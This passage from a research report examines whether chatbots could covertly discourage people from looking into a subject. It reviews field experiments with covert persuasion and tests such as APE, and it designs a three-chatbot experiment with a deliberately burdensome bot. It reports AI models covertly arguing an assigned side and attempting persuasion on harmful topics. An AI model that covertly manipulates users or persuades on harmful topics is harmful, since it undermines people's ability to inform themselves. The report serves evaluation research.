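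Velez and colleagues estimated how people would have voted on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion, which shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, would have moved it by 21 points.

The covert effect plausibly lies between roughly zero and 0.069, so for this subject and this kind of instruction, the experiment rules out a covert effect much larger than a fifth of the open one. It doesn't show that the effect was zero, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect this small could matter in a close election. A company might also get a larger effect by training a model to persuade or by giving it bolder instructions, though people would be more likely to notice.

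The experiment can't rule out this report's hypothesis, because the chatbot was meant to change people's minds, not to discourage them from looking into the subject. It added a sentence or two to otherwise normal replies. The experiment didn't test a chatbot that answered every question about basic income slowly and vaguely.

Velez and colleagues also did not report any direct measure of inquiry, such as how many sources people opened or how often they asked about basic income themselves. They did count messages, and the covert group sent about four fewer per person over the eight weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more useful figure is the number of conversations in which someone's message gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income, which was about 18 per person whether or not the chatbot was arguing covertly.

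If the arguments had made people tired of discussing work and money, the covert group should have had fewer of these conversations. It did not. This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because the openings included everyday questions about personal finances, many participants never saw the arguments, and the count leaves out anything people read elsewhere.

### Why is persuasion hard to find outside the laboratory?

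Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. The UK AI Security Institute says the real-world impact of its laboratory findings is uncertain.

Simon writes that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures, AI makes persuasion cheaper, but campaigns still have to pay for an audience.

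The field experiment suggests that reaching people is only part of the difficulty of covert persuasion. The chatbot argued its assigned side with about half of the covert group. The estimated effect was 0.034 across the whole group and 0.068 among those it reached, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the covert and open conversations.

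The rest probably has more to do with what people received. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Forgetting may also have played a part, since the effect was larger among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, though those people may have differed in other ways. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further.

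If attention is scarce, getting people to ignore a subject is easier than persuading them about it, because a persuader must first get them to listen. But a chatbot can make a subject tedious only when someone raises it. On the platform Velez and colleagues built, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%, so a chatbot that was unhelpful about immigration would have few chances to discourage anyone. Each of those chances would matter more than a chance to mention basic income in passing, because someone who raises immigration may well be trying to find something out. Even so, any large effect seems more likely on everyday questions about work and money, which came up in 4.5% of conversations.

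The lack of visible persuasion is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than against ordinary persuasion, because a campaign to change minds leaves arguments that somebody can find, while people who never looked something up leave no trace. But there would also be no trace if the effect didn't exist, so the lack of one doesn't support the hypothesis.

### When the second rating comes too soon

A rating taken straight after a conversation may be a poor guide to what people believe once they have seen more evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, but when the researchers later corrected the claims made for the theory, they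 reversed the effect of that version.

This is encouraging, but the researchers delivered the correction. Outside the study, people would have to come across it or look for it. If the conversation had also made them less willing to look, the false belief could have lasted much longer, even though their belief rating at the end of the conversation would have been the same.

Velez and colleagues followed people for longer in a pilot study. They paid people to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot. Whenever the subject came up, the chatbot was told either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions had ended, it was 0.03.

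The effect of an argument usually fades like this. In the worked example, an effect on inquiry instead grows from nothing to 13 points as the control group learns more. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey on basic income four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. That was reasonable if effects only shrink, but it meant they could not detect one that grew.

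In one of the pilot's more lasting effects, people who had talked with the one-sided chatbot were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful eight weeks after the first measurement. This could also reduce inquiry, because people who think the experts disagree may expect to learn less by consulting them. That is a guess, since nobody measured whether these participants went on to read less about the subject.

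### What averages hide

An average can also stay the same while people's views move in opposite directions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is a useful case because it compares conversations with AI to deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups and questions competing experts. The organisers then poll everyone again. The second poll reasonably approximates what people would think if learning about the issue were easy and they all did it.

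Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models. Most discussed proposals covered by earlier deliberative polls, 65 in all, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and chatbots, while a control group discussed travel. The proposals that gained support after the policy conversations tended to be those that had gained support in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. This supports the opposing case, since ordinary chatbots seem to move opinion in roughly the same direction as careful discussion.

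People's views moved closer together after the deliberative polls, with the standard deviation of opinions falling by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations with AI, it rose by 0.10 to 0.11, although this increase wasn't clearly larger than the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. Both supporters and opponents of a proposal would then become firmer in their views, with little change in the average.

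DeliberationBench would probably not detect a chatbot that discouraged inquiry. If a dull conversation left everyone's views unchanged, there would be no shifts to compare with the polls, and the result would look like that of the conversations about travel. People in the experiment rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they judged, including how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was, but all six models changed opinions to a similar extent. Outside a paid study, people who disliked a model's answers could stop asking it, and the experiment could miss that effect.

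*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, a system in which people rate a claim after every message from the model instead of only at the start and end. In one analysis, 84 people fell into two groups. The 44 in the first moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100. The 40 in the second moved by about 44, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. Averaging all 84 people gives a change of about 23 points, which is not typical of either group.

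If someone's rating stops changing, they may have stopped considering the question, but they may equally have made up their mind. Moore and colleagues warn that asking people repeatedly may itself make their answers steadier. PersuasionTrace stops measuring when the conversation ends, so it doesn't show what anyone looks up afterwards.

### Effects on other people

Evaluations usually measure only the person who talked with the model. Costello and colleagues went slightly further and asked participants to write mock social media posts about the conspiracy theory. Conversations that argued against the theory made the posts much better, while those that argued for it changed the writers' beliefs but had little effect on their posts. Counting the effects on readers as well as writers therefore makes AI look less dangerous in this case.

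An evaluation that tests only the person who talked to the AI would miss effects on the people around them. In the experiment at two Beijing universities, students learned about censored events from roommates who read foreign news. If one of those readers had stopped reading it, their roommate would probably have known less too, but an evaluation of the reader alone would not have shown this. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses concerns about groups and whole societies.

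### Counting attempts

Another kind of test measures whether a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). One model is instructed to persuade a simulated user of a claim, and another judges whether its messages contain an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to calls for serious crimes.

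Many models complied even on harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still attempted persuasion in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later test by the same organisation, found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had worsened.

Kowal and colleagues argue for counting attempts to persuade because some persuasion can't be measured. They say an attempt that seems to fail may still create doubt or affect people whom nobody tested. The same reasoning applies to inquiry. Their evaluation, APE, can examine topics on which it would be unethical to persuade real people, and it doesn't depend on anyone's stated view. But its judge checks for persuasion, so it wouldn't flag a rambling answer that takes no side.

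Researchers could instead ask a judge to look for needless length or vagueness. They would still have to find out how real people respond, because a simulated user may respond very differently. Moore and colleagues found that bare assertions sometimes persuaded an ordinary language model playing the user more than arguments did. In one case, a persuader that only repeated its position raised the simulated user's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%. A simulated user that responds this way to repetition would be a poor guide to whether repetition bores people.

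### What counts as manipulation

Companies and regulators use definitions to decide what to test. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from AI, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes this threshold as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could lead to severe harm.

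Looking things up is a behaviour, so a chatbot that stopped people doing it could in principle meet this description. But the threshold concerns direct interactions, which seems to exclude flooding, since the model never talks to the people affected. It also concerns misuse, which seems to exclude tendencies a model picks up by accident in training.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which might include wearing someone down. But they distinguish manipulation from "nudging", which changes how choices are presented. Putting a small obstacle in front of some information looks more like a nudge, so the hypothesis may describe manipulation in their sense only if the obstacle impairs people's thinking rather than just redirecting it.

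Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to the hypothesis in one respect, because it covers how people decide as well as what they end up believing. It prohibits certain manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A chatbot that makes the relevant facts tiresome to find arguably reduces a person's ability to do so, even if their opinion hasn't changed.

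The prohibition is narrow in other ways, though. The technique must be subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A secret instruction to be unhelpful about one subject might meet these conditions if the consequences were serious enough, but an accidental habit of giving long answers almost certainly wouldn't. Proving a violation would also require knowing what people would have decided if better informed, which can't be learned from a rating taken just after a conversation.

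### Would a later survey be enough?

A defender of belief-change evaluations could reply that researchers need only survey people again after six months and compare them with a control group that had an ordinary conversation. For a single factual claim, this would catch at least part of the effect. DeepMind's control group wouldn't be suitable, because its one-sided cards might also change how much people read afterward.

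The difference a later survey found would depend on how many people had a reason to look in the meantime. In the worked example, the difference reaches 13 points only once everyone has decided whether to look. If one person in ten had faced that decision by the time of the survey, the difference would be 1.3 points, which a study of ordinary size could easily miss. If researchers did find a difference, they wouldn't know whether people had looked less, forgotten more or stopped trusting what they read.

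The other reply is that an influence that never shows up in beliefs or behaviour may not matter. This is largely right. If a person would have spent an hour confirming what they already thought, a chatbot that discouraged them from checking has saved them an hour. Akbulut and colleagues would object that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. That objection applies if an operator makes a subject tedious on purpose, but it hardly applies if a model does so unintentionally.

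It is hard to establish that not checking a chatbot's answers will never harm someone. They lose nothing while the answers are right, so a study conducted during that time would find no harm to their beliefs or choices. That finding would be correct for the period studied, but the harm would appear the first time the chatbot was wrong about something important.

If the hypothesis is true, the population will still eventually hold different views or make different choices. If researchers asked enough people, waited long enough, checked their answers for accuracy and still found no difference, the hypothesis would be wrong, even if people were looking things up less.

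## How the effect could be measured

Researchers can't tell whether people are searching and reading less unless they record those activities. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual outcomes of persuasion studies as attitudes, intentions and actual behaviour. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), the score in automated tests may come from an AI judge, a simulated listener's reported beliefs, or whether the listener made a payment. Persuasion researchers rarely measure searching and reading, although these are behaviours too.

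*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) argues that persuasion is a "multidimensional process". In the study, 770 Italian adults each discussed climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety with an AI model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their original arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human it had felt. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

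People who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way, yet many participants gave fairly high ratings when asked how much the conversation had changed their views. Carrillo and colleagues treat those ratings as a sign of how influenced participants felt, rather than a direct measure of changed belief.

Inquiry could be measured too, since none of these measures shows whether anyone read about the subject between sessions. The transcripts might show part of it, because in the first three rounds of each conversation, participants could send ready-made replies that asked for more detail or whether the AI was sure. If they sent fewer each week, they may have been questioning the AI less. But they may also just have grown bored with the study, and since everyone in it talked to an AI, there is no group without one to compare them with.

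### What to record

Unprompted searches are the measure that best fits the hypothesis, because they show people deciding to find something out. Such searches are rare on any one subject, so a study would need many participants or a long follow-up period. A drop in Google searches could also mean that the chatbot answered people's questions well, or that they asked a second chatbot instead. The large persuasion experiments don't appear to have recorded unprompted searches. Velez and colleagues came closest, by logging what people chose to discuss with their chatbot.

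Counting the sources people open is easier. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) counted them and also measured changes in opinion. In the study, 394 Americans used a chatbot to research a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. People moved the cursor over sources about 27 times when the chatbot listed them in full below each answer, and about 4 times when the list was behind a button. But they clicked on less than one source on average in every layout, and they clicked most when the list was behind the button. Which layout encouraged more checking therefore depends on which count is used. Both are imperfect measures of checking, because a cursor can cross a large list by accident and people can open a page without reading it.

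Asking people whether they checked is less reliable than recording what they do. *The Decision to Verify* used a browser extension partly because repeated questions would tire participants and some might not admit what they had used. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people described how they had looked for information. The ChatGPT users' accounts included only seven instances of checking its accuracy, and a few users mentioned intending to check but didn't describe doing so.

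The time people spend before stopping is hard to interpret, because tedious answers take longer to read and could increase that time while reducing what people find out. Counting the questions people ask after they are free to leave is a better measure. Some persuasion studies already collect this data. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for example, participants could leave after two rounds of conversation or continue for up to six. Researchers should also record why people stopped. *Learning by Chatting?* distinguishes people who ended a search satisfied from those who ended it with their question unanswered.

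Researchers can use payments to measure how much people want information, or want to avoid it. *Studying Information Acquisition in the Field* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method. A person states how much money the information is worth to them, and a computer then draws a random sum. If the sum is larger than the stated value, the person gets the money, and otherwise they get the information. People do best by stating their true value, because someone who values the information at 50 cents but says 20 could end up with 30 cents instead. To detect avoidance, researchers would also have to let people pay not to know, as in the herpes experiment.

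A low price can be misleading, because people won't pay for an answer they have already found elsewhere. Capozza and colleagues suggest offering information that is hard to get outside the study. Persuasion studies don't seem to have used such payments, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* included an effortful clicking task. People who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks. Researchers could adapt the task so that clicks reveal information, much as button presses cleared the static in the smoking experiment.

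The remaining measure is how people respond to new evidence some weeks later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a partial precedent, followed people for four weeks and found that talking with AI reduced their belief in misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to recognise it themselves. People may respond weakly to new evidence because they didn't read it or because it didn't convince them, so a study has to record both whether they read it and whether it changed their minds.

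### An experiment with three chatbots

An experiment could use two ordinary questions: whether a heat pump would reduce a household's heating bill, and whether electric toothbrushes clean better than manual ones. Each participant discusses one question, chosen at random, and the other serves as the unrelated topic. Before the discussion, participants rate ten factual statements about each question, some true and some false.

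The researchers then randomly give each person one of three chatbots, all working from the same set of facts:

- The neutral chatbot answers clearly in about 60 words.
- The arguing chatbot writes as much but selects facts that favour one side.
- The burdensome chatbot takes no side and spreads the neutral chatbot's facts over about 400 words of repetition and background.

The extra words in the long answers must not add evidence or doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examines whether detail and confidence influence belief, and notes that people are often more receptive to concrete evidence and assertive language. If the long answers also sounded less certain, people might stop looking because they thought nobody knew the answer.

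After asking at least four questions, participants rate the statements again. They then get free access to a small library of good sources on both topics. They can read these, search elsewhere, ask the chatbot more questions or leave with full pay. The main outcome is whether a participant checks at least one of the chatbot's answers against another source. A yes-or-no outcome seems best because, in the studies Capozza and colleagues reviewed, rewards for accurate predictions typically had a sizeable effect on whether people got information but a small effect on how long they spent with it or which source they chose.

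A month later, everyone receives links to a new study on each topic. To distinguish people who don't look from people who look and aren't convinced, the researchers show the results to a random half of the participants, whether or not they click. Everyone then rates the statements a final time.

The unrelated topic lets researchers tell whether the burdensome chatbot put people off heat pumps or off reading in general. They can check whether the gap in reading between the two topics is smaller after the burdensome chatbot than after the neutral one. Comparing the topics within one group isn't enough, because talking about heat pumps should itself make people more curious about them. Experiments in *the demand for and avoidance of information* found that people want information more when a question has recently come to their attention.

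| Result for the burdensome chatbot, compared with the neutral one | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Same ratings just after the conversation, less checking on that topic only, less accurate ratings a month later | Supports the whole hypothesis |
| Less checking on both topics | People look less, but from general tiredness or annoyance |
| Fewer questions to the chatbot, more sources opened elsewhere | Counts against it: people changed tools |
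| Less checking, equally accurate ratings a month later | Counts against any effect on what people believe |
| No difference in checking or questions | Counts against it, if the study is large enough |

The third result is quite plausible. Someone who gets a useless answer about heat pumps still wants to know about heating bills, and the library is one click away. But people at home don't have a researcher offering them good sources, so the experiment may be biased toward the opposing case. Adding a group without the library would show how much this matters.

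If the arguing chatbot reduced checking and the burdensome one didn't, that would also count against the main form of the hypothesis. It would suggest that people stop checking once an argument has convinced them, which is closer to ordinary persuasion.

### Effort or aversion?

Suppose 30% of people check after using the neutral chatbot and 25% after using the burdensome one. The burdensome chatbot may have made some people expect checking to be more tedious, or made them dislike the subject so much that they don't want to know the answers. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers offer a random half of each group a one-sentence answer to each question instead of the library. These participants choose between two equally prominent buttons, one to see the answers and one to skip them, and wait equally long after either choice.

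If 85% of both groups choose to see the answers, the burden deterred people because reading would have taken effort. If 85% of one group and 80% of the other do, the gap remains even when the effort is removed, which suggests aversion.

The researchers could also offer the one-sentence answers to people who hadn't opened anything in the library. If people accept, that suggests the effort of reading had deterred them. Anyone who still declines is avoiding the information. Some might return only because the offer reminded them of the question, so a comparison group should get a reminder about the ordinary library. Accepting also doesn't rule out aversion, since someone with a mild dislike of the subject might read one sentence but not a whole article.

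Some people also decline information for no particular reason. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) ran versions of the game in which people can choose not to learn how their decision affects someone else. In one version, the information could only help people choose well for the other person, without any sacrifice, yet 47% didn't click to see it. When everyone had to actively choose whether to see it, the figure fell to 25%. Exley and Kessler suggest that laziness, inattention and confusion may explain much of what looks like avoidance.

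*Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* found an even larger effect of the buttons. 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Because the buttons can change the result this much, the two have to be equal.

Even with equal buttons, some people will decline information for reasons other than aversion. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) found that 13% of people left free information hidden when it involved no difficult choice, compared with 23% when their own money was at stake. Refusals on the unrelated topic provide a similar baseline here. If 15% of people decline one-sentence answers about toothbrushes, which they never discussed, a 15% refusal rate for heat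 pumps is not evidence of aversion.

### How many people?

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who check in the two groups. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. If there is no real difference, the study should wrongly report one only 5% of the time. If the real difference is as large as expected, the study should detect it 80% of the time, which is called 80% power. For a fall from 30% to 25%,

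n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250.

With three chatbots, the experiment needs about 3,750 people. If a quarter of participants drop out before the final survey, as happened in Beijing, it has to start with 5,000.

Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a fall from 30% to 29% in the share of people who check takes about 32,600 people in each group. That fall could still matter, since in a country with 40 million chatbot users it would mean 400,000 fewer people checking. If a study with 1,250 people per group found no difference, it would rule out only falls larger than about 3.5 percentage points.

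The test for effort and aversion also requires a large sample. To show that a five-point gap disappears when the answers take no effort, researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. With the figures above, that takes about 2,050 people in each of four groups.

Another problem with real-world studies is that many participants never encounter the chatbot's influence. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% of their covert group would have taken another 11 weeks if they hadn't changed the platform. If a burdensome chatbot reached 60% of its group and reduced checking by five points among the people it reached, the average fall across the whole group would be three points, and each group would need about 3,550 people.

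The effect on belief is even harder to detect. In the worked example with stakes from 0 to 20, looking raised average belief in a true claim by about 25 points out of 100. If 5% fewer people look, average belief falls by only 1.25 points. Assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that drop would take about 6,300 people in each group, five times as many as detecting the fall in checking.

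An experiment would need fewer participants if researchers first measured how often each person checks answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, most participants checked either every answer or none, so a person's past checking should predict their later checking well. If the correlation between the two were 0.7, adjusting for past checking would roughly halve the number of people needed.

### Logs and surveys

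Companies already have records of what millions of people do. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) used a news site's logs to compare 10,922 searchers who got AI answers with 26,639 who didn't. From their first search onward, those with AI answers opened 14% more text, counting both articles and answers (1,953 words against 1,710). The AI answers account for 126 of the 243 extra words, so these readers also opened more article text. This supports the opposing case, at least for people who were already searching a news site.

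Chat logs are much harder to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose a chatbot company found that users asked fewer follow-up questions after long answers. The long answers might have bored them, or might have told them everything they wanted to know. People may also get long answers mainly when they ask hard questions. The company could rule out this last explanation by varying answer length at random, but it would then be running an experiment rather than analyzing existing logs.

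Logs also usually cover only one site, so they don't show whether people who leave are reading elsewhere. People don't always replace what they stop reading, though. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were paid to give up Facebook for a month. The participants didn't seek more news from other sources, and they consumed less news and knew less about it.

National surveys can cover every source of information at once. They can also show which subjects people look into, and so where there is inquiry that AI could deter. Yearly surveys could show whether fewer people look things up as chatbots spread. But a fall might also come from a quieter year for news, and heavy chatbot users may have been less inclined to check things before they used one. Surveys also rely on people's memories and honesty.

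### The ethics of putting people off

An experiment like this deliberately makes some people less likely to find something out, and fully informing them in advance would probably spoil the results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people are less persuaded when a chatbot's persuasive purpose is disclosed. People who know that a chatbot is tedious on purpose might similarly respond by looking elsewhere.

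Participants could instead agree beforehand to use one of several chatbots. They would know that some are less helpful or less balanced than others, but not which one they will get. The researchers should avoid urgent medical, legal and voting questions, and exclude anyone about to make a decision on the topic, such as a person choosing a heating system that month. They should also let people leave at any time without losing pay.

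Afterwards, the researchers should explain what they did and give all participants a short, clear summary of the facts. The summary supplies the missing information, but it may not restore participants' interest in the subject. A later check could show whether participants in the burdensome condition were still reading less. The researchers could also stop recruiting if early results showed a large or lasting effect.

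Tracking what people read intrudes on their privacy. The extension in *The Decision to Verify* ran only during the task, showed participants the addresses it had recorded and let them remove any they wanted. A month-long study would be more intrusive, so it should record only visits related to the two topics. Participants may remove the visits that researchers most want to see, but protecting their privacy justifies losing that data.

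Publishing the results could also help someone who wants to make a subject tedious. Researchers can limit this risk by testing one obviously burdensome style instead of searching for the most effective one.

Researchers could also test this without discouraging anyone, by giving half the participants an ordinary chatbot and the other half one that is unusually clear and easy to check. Chen and Yang did something similar when they gave students more access to news. If the second group looked further and knew more a month later, that would show that the effort required affects how much people inquire. It wouldn't show that added tedium has an equal and opposite effect, because people who will read a clear paragraph may soon give up on a tedious one.
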